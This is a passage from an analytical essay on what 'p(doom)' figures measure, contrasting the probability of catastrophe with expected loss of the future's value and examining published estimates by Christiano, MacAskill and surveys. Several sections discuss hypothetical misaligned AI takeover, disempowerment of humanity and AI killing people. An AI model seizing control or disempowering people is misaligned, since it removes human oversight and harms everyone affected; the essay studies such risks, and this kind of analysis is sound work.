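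With the numbers above, a takeover by worthless AI that displaced such aliens would be worth $-0.11$, a loss of about 112%, whereas extinction would leave the aliens alone. For this case, MacAskill and Trammell propose a different baseline, in which non-sentient AI with a valueless goal, such as making paperclips, takes over and spreads. They add that the existence of aliens would still lower $F$, but this seems wrong on their own three assumptions. The paperclip-making AI would take as much from the aliens as we would, so when we measure from that baseline the subtraction disappears and $F$ returns to $f/f^*$.

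### An average that may not exist

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson raises a more basic problem in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026). He argues that the expected value of the future may be undefined on moral views that combine three claims: a life counts equally wherever and whenever someone lives it, the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in all its lives, and an option is better than another if its expected value is higher.

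His argument uses a model of the distant future, after the point where our evidence about particular events runs out. Life exists in separate clusters, perhaps in different galaxies. The expansion of the universe eventually carries the clusters so far apart that no disaster can travel from one to another. In any period each cluster has some chance of dying out, and at least as large a chance of founding a new one. Total value is proportional to the number of years that all the clusters survive, added together, and it may be positive or negative depending on whether life in them is good or miserable. Wilkinson replaces the resulting probability distribution with a simpler one that behaves in the same way, which he calls the Aquila game:

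$$p(v) = \frac{a}{b + |v|\sqrt{|v|}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. For large positive $v$ this is close to $a/v^{1.5}$. Enormous values are improbable, and the probabilities add up to 1 as they should. But a value multiplied by its probability is about $a/\sqrt{v}$, and adding these products up as far as some large value $N$ gives roughly $2a\sqrt{N}$. The sum keeps growing as $N$ grows. The good futures therefore contribute plus infinity to the average and the bad ones minus infinity, and the two do not add up to anything. No single outcome is infinitely good or bad.

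The model is speculative, as Wilkinson says. But if it has even a small probability of being right, the overall forecast has no defined expected value, because mixing the Aquila game with any ordinary forecast produces another forecast without one.

One objection is that growth cannot continue forever. Forethought points out that the most widely accepted physical theories seem to allow only a finite, though astronomically large, number of ways to arrange matter and energy in the accessible universe. Wilkinson replies that we do not know that unending growth is impossible. Similarly, he argues that there is some chance that no physical event could destroy every cluster at once. He thinks future lives are more likely to be good than bad, because people will probably try to make their descendants happy and have better technology for doing so. But this only makes the distribution lopsided, and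 the positive and negative parts of the average are both still infinite.

If expected value is our only guide, then no action is better than any other, not even saving a child's life compared with doing nothing. Wilkinson considers two ways to avoid this absurd conclusion. One is to be sensitive to risk, so that as values become more extreme, good or bad, further increases matter less to how we rank options. If this effect is strong enough, the average exists again. The other, which he prefers, is Invariant Value Theory. It orders the possible outcomes from worst to best, removes an equal amount of probability from each end and averages the rest. The option's value is the number this average approaches as the amount removed shrinks to zero. For a symmetric Aquila game, the two sides cancel however much is removed, so the value is 0. An extension of the theory compares two actions by taking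 the difference between their outcomes at the same point in each ordering.

Critics can object that removing slivers of equal size is an arbitrary way to order the sum. Wilkinson answers that only this procedure always values a gamble that is symmetric about some number at that number. The extended theory also violates Independence, the principle that if one option is better than another, it stays better when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. He replies that any theory that satisfies Independence must violate some other very plausible condition. The extended theory also implies that even a tiny increase in the chance that future lives are good outweighs any finite benefit to people alive now, which he concedes is perhaps counterintuitive.

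The extended theory ranks actions, but it does not always restore a usable doom figure. If the future is a symmetric Aquila game, its invariant value is 0 and the "expected loss" is 100%, the same as for certain extinction. If the future is tilted towards good lives, the trimmed average rises without limit as the slivers shrink, so the share of value lost cannot be calculated. The probability of catastrophe avoids this problem because the chance that a loss exceeds a given cut-off is defined for any probability distribution.

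### Half the resources and half the value

Another response is to reject the assumption that value keeps growing in proportion to the number of good lives. The alien adjustment relies on this assumption, as do most arguments that humanity stands to lose nearly everything.

In one possible future, AI systems claim the rest of the reachable universe and leave humanity the Solar System. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion, citing Armstrong and Sandberg's 2013 work on intergalactic colonisation. *Cosmic endowment*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about mathematics and AI alignment, estimates that probes from Earth could reach about $4 \times 10^{20}$ stars. If value is linear in resources, humanity keeps about one part in $4 \times 10^{20}$ of the value, so the loss is practically total. The invented distribution assigned a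 similar takeover a value of 0.001, but if value is strictly linear, humans would need about 4 million galaxies to reach that value.

This assumes that the AI systems create nothing of value with their share. If their civilisation produced a tenth as much value per star as ours would have, the loss would be about 90%. Whether AI systems can have good lives may therefore affect the share of value lost far more than how many stars they leave to us.

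The future might be very good for the people living around the one remaining star. The essay argues that technologically mature AI systems would have no practical use for humans, and so no reason to make them suffer to get something from them, as farmers do with factory-farmed animals. If the systems cared about human welfare even slightly, looking after people as well as the available matter allowed would take very little of their resources. Arbital estimates that solar panels surrounding a star could power about $10^{42}$ computer operations per second, and that a human mind needs about $10^{16}$, though the second estimate is admittedly rough. One star could then support $10^{26}$ minds at once, over ten million billion times the number of people now alive.

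*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* still counts the loss of the galaxies as a real harm to those people. The limited matter around one star can support only so much computation, so no human mind could grow to match the strongest AI systems. After the stars have burned out, a small stock of resources will also run out sooner than a large one, which limits how long people and civilisations can last.

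A linear view counts all of this as almost nothing. A bounded view need not. Forethought describes bounded total utilitarianism, on which the value of an outcome $o$ is

$$V(o) = f\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(o)\right).$$

Here $v_i(o)$ is the wellbeing of individual $i$ in outcome $o$, counted as 0 for anyone who does not exist in that outcome, and $f$ is now an increasing function that never exceeds some upper limit. One more happy person always makes the world better, but by less as the total rises.

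For example, suppose a future with total wellbeing $x$ has value $f(x) = x/(x+k)$, which never reaches 1, and a flourishing civilisation in the Solar System has a total wellbeing of 1. If $k$ is 0.05, this civilisation is worth $1/1.05$, or about 0.95, and a civilisation that fills all the reachable galaxies is worth almost exactly 1. Losing everything beyond the Solar System reduces the future's value by about 5%, and losing half the galaxies reduces it by almost nothing. But if $k$ is 1,000, the Solar System civilisation is worth about 0.001, and the loss is 99.9%. An upper limit on value therefore makes the loss small only if a civilisation confined to the Solar System can already get close to that limit.

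Common sense seems to suggest that value levels off early. In Forethought's "Common-sense utopia", 100 billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. They belong to many different cultures, science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and neither animals nor artificial beings suffer much. This might be possible within the Solar System, and to many people it sounds like it has a large part of the value that any future could have.

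Forethought tests this with a choice between a guaranteed Common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of near-term painless extinction. Intuitively, no future is good enough to justify the gamble. But refusing it shows only that the utopia has more than 0.1% of the better future's value. To conclude that the utopia has more than half, one would also have to refuse a coin flip between extinction and the better future. Many people would refuse that too, though some of them might do so simply because they dislike risking everyone's life.

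On bounded views, the value of what we do today depends on how well people lived in ancient societies and on how many aliens there are, because the total includes everyone who ever lives. Forethought thinks this is absurd. Greaves's subtraction removes uncontacted aliens from an additive sum, but not from the total to which a bounded curve is applied. If alien civilisations elsewhere already have $10^{30}$ times the wellbeing of a flourishing Solar System, anything we add is so small that the curve above is almost straight over the whole range, and the loss in the Solar System case is again nearly total. This does not hold for every bounded function, although Forethought makes the point about bounded views in general. With the hyperbolic tangent, which Forethought mentions as an example, a large background makes all our contributions tiny but hardly changes their sizes relative to one another.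 If the Solar System provided most of the available value without aliens, it would still do so with them.

Futures can also have negative value. If goodness has a limit and badness has none, terrible futures dominate the calculation. Forethought supposes that Common-sense utopia is close to the upper limit and that there are roughly $10^{22}$ accessible star systems. The worst possible future, with all those systems optimised for badness, would then be more than $10^{22}$ times as far below zero as the best future is above it. On this view, anyone who gives that worst future a probability above about 1 in $10^{22}$ has an expected loss above 100%.

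Someone undecided between the two views might average them. The Solar System case is a loss of nearly 100% on the linear view and 5% on the bounded one, so equal confidence in each gives an average of about 52%. This assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on both views, which is one of several ways to compare moral theories. Philosophers have not agreed on any of them, and some doubt that such comparisons are meaningful.

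### People who never exist

On the linear view, a happy civilisation around one star is a disaster mainly because of the people who might have lived elsewhere. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist cannot be worse off. Failing to create trillions of happy people across the galaxy is then more like a couple's decision not to have a child, and is not a loss comparable to killing people or making their lives worse.

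Such a view could put the loss in the Solar System case near 0% if everyone who does live has a good life. The loss might still be above zero because of its effects on people alive today. If AI could have let them live for an astronomically long time and grow into much greater minds, the limited matter around a single star would eventually leave them worse off. They might also resent having no say in what happens to the rest of the universe, even if they had everything they could use.

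The same view also changes the bottom of the scale, because it changes the value of extinction. Extinction would cut short more than eight billion lives, which is terrible by any ordinary standard, but on this view the loss doesn't include the generations that might have followed. Greaves says it is less clear how bad extinction would be on a person-affecting approach than on one that adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. Permanent dictatorship may then look worse than extinction, since people would be born into bad lives.

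A strict person-affecting view has trouble counting even dictatorship as a loss. A regime that lasts for centuries changes who is born, so its subjects in 2300 would not have existed in a free society. As long as their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the regime has made any of them worse off. Most people would still call the dictatorship the worse future, but measuring how much worse requires comparing the lives of different people, and a strict view provides no way to do that.

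### Judging from the status quo

Many people would refuse to call this a near-total loss for the simpler reason that they compare the future with the present. We do not have 4 billion galaxies, and almost nobody is counting on getting them. Without them, people would miss out on an improvement, but what they fear is that their lives might get much worse or end. It seems absurd to put someone who never receives a galaxy in the same category as someone an AI kills.

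This objection is that 100% should be set at a fourth mark, the continuation of life as it is now. Extinction would still be a total loss. A Common-sense utopia in the Solar System would be worth far more than 100%, so its loss would be negative and it would count as a triumph.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* replies that humanity is at present the only known intelligent species in a position to claim those galaxies, and that even if alien civilisations turn up, a substantial part of the reachable universe would still be available to us. This opportunity is part of our current situation, and we lose it once we create a rival on Earth that takes the resources first. The essay adds that we could delay AI instead of building it soon or never. If having AI within ten years would leave us a sliver of the universe, we could wait, perhaps for a thousand years, and try to keep much more.

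The reply is right that the status quo includes humanity's potential, but it does not show that we would use it. Without advanced AI, humanity might destroy itself in some other way, or decide that travelling to other galaxies is too expensive. Few of us would call people doomed if they were flourishing on Earth and had chosen to stay there. But they could still change their minds later, unlike people whom AI systems had confined to one star.

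## Why the expected loss is usually the higher figure

The person with the invented distribution expects humanity to lose 56% of the future's value. That is well above the 20% chance of losing at least nine-tenths of it, but below the 80% chance of losing at least half. Which figure is higher depends on how much value humanity loses in futures without a catastrophe and how much it keeps in futures with one.

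### Splitting the average

Let $C$ be the event that a catastrophe happens, and $p$ its probability. The average loss over all futures is the average over those with a catastrophe and the average over those without, each weighted by its probability:

$$E[L] = p\,E[L \mid C] + (1-p)\,E[L \mid \text{no } C].$$

If every catastrophe destroyed all value, the term $p\,E[L \mid C]$ would simply be $p$. In fact some value may remain, on average a share $1 - E[L \mid C]$. Separating this out gives

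$$E[L] = p + (1-p)\,E[L \mid \text{no } C] - p\,\big(1 - E[L \mid C]\big).$$

The expected loss equals the probability of catastrophe, plus the value lost in futures without a catastrophe, minus the value salvaged in futures with one. It is higher than the probability of catastrophe exactly when the value lost is greater than the value salvaged.

For the invented distribution, the terms are as follows, in percentage points of the best feasible future's value.

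| Cut-off | Probability of catastrophe | Lost without a catastrophe | Salvaged after one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (extinction only) | 10 | 46 | 0 | 56 |
| 90% | 20 | 36 | 0.01 | 56 |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 6 | 56 |
| 50% | 80 | 0 | 24 | 56 |

Lowering the cut-off from a 60% loss of value to a 50% loss turns the mediocre free future into a catastrophe. That future has a 40% probability and loses 55% of its value, so it contributes 22 points to the expected loss. The probability of catastrophe rises by the full 40 points, as if the remaining 18 points of value were also lost. The only future that is still not a catastrophe is the best feasible one, which loses nothing, so the expected loss has to be the lower figure.

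### How far apart the two figures can be

Suppose that no future is worse than extinction or better than the best feasible one, so that $L$ lies between 0 and 1. A catastrophe then loses at least $t$ and at most everything. Any other future loses at least nothing and less than $t$. Putting the smallest possible losses into the decomposition gives $t\,p$, and putting in the largest gives $p + t(1-p)$, so

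$$t\,p \;\le\; E[L] \;\le\; p + t\,(1-p).$$

The lower bound is a form of Markov's inequality. The expected loss is therefore at most $p(1-t)$ below $p$ and at most $t(1-p)$ above it.

With a strict cut-off, $1-t$ is small, so the expected loss cannot be much lower than $p$. If $t$ is 90% and $p$ is 20%, the expected loss must be at least 18% but could be almost 92%. At a cut-off of 99.9%, the range runs from 19.98% to almost 99.92%. The expected loss can be so much higher than $p$ because a strict cut-off does not count many terrible futures as catastrophes. A lax cut-off can reverse this. With $t$ at 50% and $p$ at 80%, the expected loss could be 40 points lower than $p$ but at most 10 points higher.

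The expected loss can be higher than the probability of catastrophe, $p$, even if the futures without a catastrophe are not very bad. With the cut-off at 90% and $p$ at 20%, the value remaining after catastrophes reduces the expected loss by at most 2 percentage points. The other futures have a combined probability of 80%, so an average loss above 2.5% in them more than offsets this reduction. Only someone very confident in whoever survives would expect a smaller average loss.

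Someone who knows only the expected loss can use the same bounds in reverse. If the expected loss is 56%, the probability of losing at least nine-tenths of the value is at most $0.56/0.9$, or about 62%, and could be zero. An expected loss of 95% is more informative because it implies a probability above 50%. If the probability were 50% or lower, the average loss could not reach 95% even if all the remaining futures lost nearly nine-tenths of their value.

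The upper bound fails if some futures are worse than extinction, because a catastrophe can then add more than its own probability to the expected loss. The person in the previous section feared a 1% chance of a future worth −60 and expected to lose nothing otherwise, so their expected loss was 61%.

Much writing on existential risk assumes that catastrophes are about equally bad. *Total existential risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum (a web forum about effective altruism), compares risks by how much each adds to the overall probability of existential catastrophe. This works only if the risks are about equally severe. The entry argues that they usually are, since permanent collapse may be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but both are incalculably worse than a future in which humanity fulfils its potential. On that assumption, $E[L \mid C]$ is close to 1 because catastrophes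 leave almost none of the future's value, and the expected loss is practically never below $p$.

The entry makes an exception for "hellish" catastrophes, which create suffering on an astronomical scale. It also warns that a technology can both cause catastrophes and bring humanity closer to its potential, as AI might. Such a technology raises $p$ but lowers $E[L \mid \text{no } C]$, so comparing risks by probability alone would leave out the benefit.

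Forethought's model of the future makes the same simplification. It multiplies the probability of surviving this century ($S$, for Surviving) by the expected value of the future if humanity does ($F$, for Flourishing). The probability of catastrophe is $1-S$, and the expected loss is about $1 - SF$. MacAskill and Trammell give three pairs of estimates that they find reasonable, and across these pairs the expected loss rises as the probability of catastrophe falls. If $S$ is 65% and $F$ is 50%, catastrophe has a probability of 35% and the expected loss is about 68%. If $S$ is 95% and $F$ is 5%, the figures are 5% and 95%. If $S$ is 99% and $F$ is 1%, they are 1% and 99%.

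These expected losses are, if anything, too low. The model defines $F$ assuming that humanity survives long after this century, perhaps for a billion years, and leaves out the chance that it doesn't. If the probability of that later survival were 80%, the expected loss for the first pair would be $1 - 0.65 \times 0.8 \times 0.5$, or 74%, while the probability of catastrophe by 2100 would still be 35%. A forecast with a deadline excludes later catastrophes, but they also reduce the value of the whole future. This widens the gap between the two figures even for someone who thinks that any civilisation that lasts will flourish.

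### Losses from several causes

So far $E[L]$ has covered losses from all causes. People more often want to know how much of the loss comes from AI, pandemics or war, but separate figures for each can add up to more than 100%.

Suppose that the future would be worth 100% if none of these causes did any harm, and that each cause $i$ removes a fraction $\ell_i$ of whatever value the others leave. The share that remains is the product of the terms $1-\ell_i$. If the causes are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages. Writing $d_i$ for the average of $\ell_i$,

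$$E[L] = 1 - (1-d_1)(1-d_2)\cdots(1-d_n).$$

Two causes that each remove half the value in expectation remove 75% between them, because the second halves only what the first leaves. Ten causes that each remove 10% leave $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the value.

Probabilities of survival multiply in the same way. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers a civilisation that faces $N$ independent existential threats, and multiplies together the fractions of civilisations that survive each. It starts by assuming that every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the average is one half for each threat and the chance of surviving them all is $2^{-N}$, or about 6% for four threats. The result depends heavily on how the threats are counted, since splitting pandemics into natural and engineered ones would halve the calculated chance of survival without any new evidence.

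But when losses are partial, the probability of catastrophe does not combine across causes as simply as the expected loss does. Ten independent causes that each have a 10% chance of destroying everything give an expected loss of 65%, and so do ten causes that are each certain to destroy 10% of the remaining value. The probability of catastrophe is also 65% in the first case. In the second it is zero if a catastrophe means losing at least 90% of the value, because 35% always remains. It would still be zero with 21 such losses but 100% with 22, even though none of the 22 could cause a catastrophe by itself.

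Both calculations assume independence, which is doubtful, because a society that handles one danger badly will probably handle others badly too. MacAskill and Trammell give an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and $F$ is 19%. In the badly run world, the risk is 38% and $F$ is 1%. On average, survival has a probability of 80% and $F$ is 10%, and multiplying these gives an expected value of 8%. The correct figure is

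$$0.5 \times 0.98 \times 0.19 + 0.5 \times 0.62 \times 0.01 \approx 0.096,$$

so the expected loss is about 90% rather than 92%. The difference arises because the world most likely to survive is also the one that would do the most with its survival.

### How many things can each cost 10%?

People sometimes argue that any single large loss is unlikely because of the way losses combine. The argument comes from AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview with a researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want. Christiano put alignment at "10% doominess", and explained that failure to align AI makes the future 10% worse in expectation than it would otherwise be. He called the number made up. He added that most things cannot destroy 10% of the future's expected value, because if many could, no value would be left in the end.

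Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, summarised the remark in his newsletter as a claim that only a few things can each reduce the future's expected value by 10%, since otherwise there would be none left. A reader objected that this seemed odd. If ten Death Stars were waiting to attack Earth, and each would remove 90% of the remaining expected value, the first would reduce it from 100 to 10, the second to 1 and the third to 0.1, and it would never reach zero however many arrived.

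The objection is correct about Shah's summary but barely affects the original remark. Christiano had said that a hundred such things would leave the future with perhaps a thousandth of its value, or much less, and admitted that he was bad at arithmetic, so he was already multiplying. The correct figure is $0.9^{100}$, or about one part in 38,000, which is almost nothing. However, a hundred is a lot of causes. Seven would leave just under half of the future's value, and twenty would still leave 12%.

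The possible number of such losses therefore depends on how much value one thinks remains after all of them. Someone who expects humanity to achieve half of what it could can believe in at most six losses of 10%. Someone who expects 10% can believe in 21, and someone with Forethought's most pessimistic estimate of $F$ can believe in about 43. In an interview with Filan (2021) two years later, Christiano described alignment as a loss of 10% or 20% and said there could not be many 20% losses before no potential remained. But he also said that alignment accounts for only a minority of humanity's failure to reach its potential. If the other causes together account for more of the loss than alignment does, several of them could each be about as large as alignment.

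A deeper problem is that the argument assumes the future still has a good deal of expected value, and it may not. There might really be a hundred serious threats, and the fact that they would leave the future with almost no expected value is not evidence against them.

One can defend the argument as a claim about where the value lies. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is robust and faces no threats, and a 50% chance that it is fragile and faces a hundred, each of which removes 10% of the remaining value. The expected value is then almost exactly 50%, and practically all of it comes from the robust world. Treating the threats as independent would be badly wrong, because each removes 5% on average, and a hundred successive losses of 5% would leave only 0.6%. Someone deciding what to do might reasonably focus on the robust world, if their actions could make a difference there. But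 the fragile world is still as likely as the robust one, so this defence gives a forecaster no reason to think that any particular threat is small.

Christiano's 10% is an expected loss, not the probability that AI systems end up misaligned. He told Filan that he has no clear line between moderate and drastic losses, and often thinks in terms of the expected fraction of potential lost. The 10% or 20% already allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. If people failed at it as badly as possible, he would expect to lose close to 100% of that potential. If every failure were that severe, an expected loss of 10% would correspond to a probability of failure of roughly 10%. But in the 2019 interview he had said that even unaligned AI is "probably not that bad". If misaligned AI destroyed only half the future's value on average, the same 10% would require a 20% chance of misalignment. The probability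 of a named event, such as misalignment or takeover, can therefore easily exceed the expected loss from that event, because the name doesn't guarantee a minimum loss as a strict cut-off does.

### Dividing the loss among its causes

People who agree on the total loss may still disagree about how much of it to attribute to AI. If ten successive losses each remove 10% of the remaining value, the first removes 10 points of the original value and the last removes just under 4, although the causes are equally destructive. If AI is one of the ten causes, the share attributed to it depends on its place in the order. Preventing only the AI loss would recover just under 4 points regardless of the order, because the other nine losses would still occur.

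A commenter on Shah's newsletter describes a more extreme case, in which AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear war would each be enough to guarantee an existential catastrophe. Removing only one or two of these dangers would gain nothing, so the loss from each is zero if we measure it by the gain from removing that danger alone. Removing all three would gain an astronomical amount.

The causes can also be hard to separate. Christiano expects AI to speed up change so much that centuries' worth might happen in a few years. If a nuclear war broke out during those years, people would probably see it as something AI had caused. To the AI systems running most of that civilisation, it might seem like one more failure of coordination after many generations of change. He compares blaming AI for such a war to counting nuclear war as a risk of the industrial revolution. He considers this way of counting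 reasonable, though it would make a great many risks AI risks. His own 10% covers only failures of alignment. Someone who shared his whole forecast but attributed later wars to AI would report a higher expected loss from AI.

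## What published estimates measure

Most figures that journalists quote as p(doom) are probabilities of an event, but the event varies. Scribner lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei's figure is for a catastrophic outcome, which need not mean extinction. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is making a wild guess. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who refuses to give a number because he thinks asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. The figures on Scribner's list do not measure how good a future each person expects if the catastrophe does not happen.

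### Christiano's 46%

In 2019 Christiano used "doominess" to mean an expected loss. In April 2023 he published a set of probabilities instead, mainly because some listeners had misread a few numbers he quoted on a podcast. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for smarter systems that those systems build later. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism. He gave a 46% chance that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years.

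The 46% is the probability of a broad event, though it could be mistaken for an expected loss because it is much higher than the other two figures and concerns the whole future. Christiano reached it by adding the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other ways of ruining the future while technology changes very fast, such as driving ourselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

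Calculating an expected loss from these probabilities also requires estimating how bad each outcome would be. The losses in this table are invented, and the 9% is treated as a chance of extinction, which Christiano said was roughly what he had assumed.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability | Invented loss | Points of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 90% | 20 |
| Extinction without a takeover | 9% | 100% | 9 |
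| Future ruined in some other way | 15% | 50% | 7.5 |
| None of these | 54% | 0% | 0 |

The expected loss is about 36%, ten percentage points below the probability of the broad event. If the futures in the last row also lost 60% of their value on average, the expected loss would be about 69%. Christiano's forecast is compatible with both figures.

Christiano asked readers to treat his 2023 estimates as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next. The estimates are also more than three years old. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the circumstances behind such estimates have changed dramatically in a year, as AI systems have become much more autonomous and much better at cyberattacks and at speeding up AI research. Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, has since joined its board. His figures are best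 read as an example of how one person separated several questions, and may not be what he thinks now.

Christiano gave this event a probability of 46%. One reader replied that their own estimate was 80% to 90% and that they had expected Christiano's to be closer to 20% than to 50%, so the two disagreed less than the reader had thought. The reader also asked what to call the event, since more than half of the 46% came from outcomes other than AI takeover.

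Conversely, people who nearly agree about extinction can give very different figures for doom. Another commenter reports that Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, puts his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. The commenter's own figures are 60% and 10%. Extinction by 2050 therefore makes up at least three-quarters of Buterin's p(doom) but a sixth of the commenter's.

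Another objection to the 46% is that "good" and "irreversibly messed up" do not cover every possibility. The critic imagines a single immortal dictator who holds all political power. Whether that future is irreversibly bad depends on the dictator's psychology, and the tyranny might last a thousand years and then give way to something wonderful. Anyone answering Christiano's question has to put this future in one class or the other. Estimating an expected loss does not require that choice. But if a billion good years followed the thousand bad ones, the tyranny would take up about a millionth of the whole period. The share of value lost could then be close to zero, even though everyone who lived under the dictator would have reason to call this outcome doom.

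### Averages of deaths and of control

Christiano also gave an average, though not of future value. He wrote that his probability that more than half of humans die was fairly close to the fraction of humans he expected to die. The two can agree if he thinks that AI will probably kill either nearly everyone or hardly anyone. Suppose that there is a 20% chance of an outcome in which most people die, that 85% of people die on average in such outcomes, and that 4% die on average in the others. The expected fraction is then

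$$0.2 \times 0.85 + 0.8 \times 0.04 = 0.202.$$

The survivors of mass-death outcomes roughly offset the victims of milder ones.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives an average and a probability that are further apart. It estimates that if misaligned AI takes over, around 50% of people now alive will die in expectation, while extinction is only around 25% likely. Extinction contributes about 25 of the 50 percentage points, so the rest must come from takeovers that leave some people alive. These are about 75% of cases, so they kill about a third of people on average. The two figures differ partly because extinction is a stricter event than Christiano's. A takeover that kills 90% of people adds to the expected deaths but does not count as extinction.

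Neither average is an expected loss of future value. An AI takeover in which nobody dies adds nothing to expected deaths, but on a linear view of value, humanity might lose almost all of its future value.

Other forecasters have averaged how much control humans lose. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, drew on dozens or hundreds of historical comparisons, such as the emergence of a species much more intelligent than its relatives, and weighted them by how informative they seemed. From these, he estimated that AI's expected share of control over the world was far higher than the chance of human extinction, and he thought the chance of an existential catastrophe should lie between the two. He calls the exercise rough and non-academic. To turn an average loss of control into a loss of value, he would also need to estimate what AI systems would do with their control and how good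 that would be.

### People who state an expected loss

Christiano's 10% from 2019 is the clearest case of someone using the language of doom for an average loss. He wanted to estimate how much good one more researcher could do. An average loss is more useful for this than the probability of misalignment, which he would have had to combine with an estimate of how bad misalignment is. In the AI Impacts interview, he guessed that understanding the problem much better could cut the loss from 10% to 5%, and that one additional person could easily achieve a thousandth of that reduction. This comes to one part in 20,000 of the future's expected value, which he called a good deal.

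Christiano's interviewer then remarked that 10% was lower than the figures of many other people who worried about AI. Christiano agreed and said that his conception of the problem was narrower and left out most of what people normally worry about. The comparison also calls for caution because his 10% was an average loss, which might have been lower than his probability that alignment fails.

Collections of estimates contain the same mixture. A commenter who keeps a database of existential risk estimates compared the results of Bensinger's survey with about fifteen earlier figures, including one from Christiano. The commenter warned that most of the figures were not directly comparable, and that Christiano's covered only one type of alignment failure. Christiano's figure was probably the 10% from 2019, in which case the commenter should also have warned that it was an average loss. In March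 2023 Scott Alexander listed Christiano at 10% to 20%, among other people's probabilities. Christiano had given Filan the same range as an expected loss, though Alexander may have taken it from somewhere else.

Christiano's averages also leave out a kind of loss that he told Filan he was scared of, in which humanity goes wrong while working out what it wants. AI might change how people talk to one another and think about how to live. If this led them down a bad path, they would be content with the result, and nobody outside the system would tell them to try again. This loss could be very large even if the people living through it never recognised any event as a catastrophe.

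MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, gives numbers for losses of every kind. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be worth 10% of the best feasible one. A failure to survive loses essentially everything, and survival loses nine-tenths. The expected loss is therefore

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.92,$$

or 92%. Twenty of the 92 points come from catastrophes and 72 from futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill uses the numbers as an illustration, but says that they are close to his views, which are that the chance of survival is greater than 80% and the value of survival less than 10%. Anyone who accepts both of these limits has an expected loss above 90%, because even certain survival would leave a future worth less than a tenth of what it could be.

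The size of the loss depends mainly on MacAskill's judgement about the value of ordinary good futures. He thinks a society like ours, without its most glaring flaws and with plenty of what we now want, might be much closer in value to today's world than to the best feasible future. Someone might agree with him about the chance of survival but think that surviving humanity would achieve 90% of what it could. Their expected loss would be 28%, which is 64 points lower than his.

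Alexander's March 2023 list put MacAskill at 3%, making him one of the least worried people on it. The 3% was for AI, whereas the 20% in his later illustration covers every cause of a near-worthless future this century. Part of the gap between 3% and 92% therefore comes from the wider range of causes, and the rest from counting partial losses.

Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, combines a low probability with a belief in large losses elsewhere. He gave his figures in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. His 2.6% for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone is a product of five judgements. He gives a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, a 30% chance that better methods also fail, a 40% chance that nobody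 shuts the systems down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that they could then kill or disempower everyone. Each judgement assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed, and

$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 \approx 0.026.$$

He adds a chance of perhaps 8% that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way. But he thinks most of the loss of value comes from sources other than AI-caused extinction, and that futures that are merely less good than they could be are the more pressing threat.

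He does not say how large the total loss is. If both kinds of AI catastrophe destroyed all value, they would account for 10.6 percentage points of it. The total would then have to exceed 21% for most of the loss to come from other sources, but it could be 25% or 95%. He does not find 2.6% reassuring either. He thinks a reader is much more likely to die because a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone than in a car accident. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to the review, praises him for a mood that it says most sceptics lack.

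### What the surveys asked

In a 2021 survey, Bensinger asked roughly 117 people how likely the future was to be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, and 44 replied. They worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Bensinger worked. The mean probability they gave for such a loss resulting from too little technical safety research was about 30%, and the median was 20%. For a loss resulting from AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, the mean was about 40% and the median 30%. Individual answers included 2% and 98%.

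One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, found "drastically less" confusing. It might describe a future far better than the present that could have been drastically better still, or it might describe the destruction of the world. The respondent would have given a higher figure for the broader meaning and a lower one for the narrower, and tried to choose a number between them. The 20% should therefore not be read as an estimate of either probability.

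Bensinger's instructions also limited which losses the first question measured. He asked people to compare our future with that of an otherwise similar world that made a huge effort on technical safety, not a world where God handed us the perfect program. Someone who expected humanity to waste nine-tenths of the future's value with or without such an effort could therefore honestly answer 5%. For this reason, the answers cannot be used as estimates of expected loss relative to the best feasible future.

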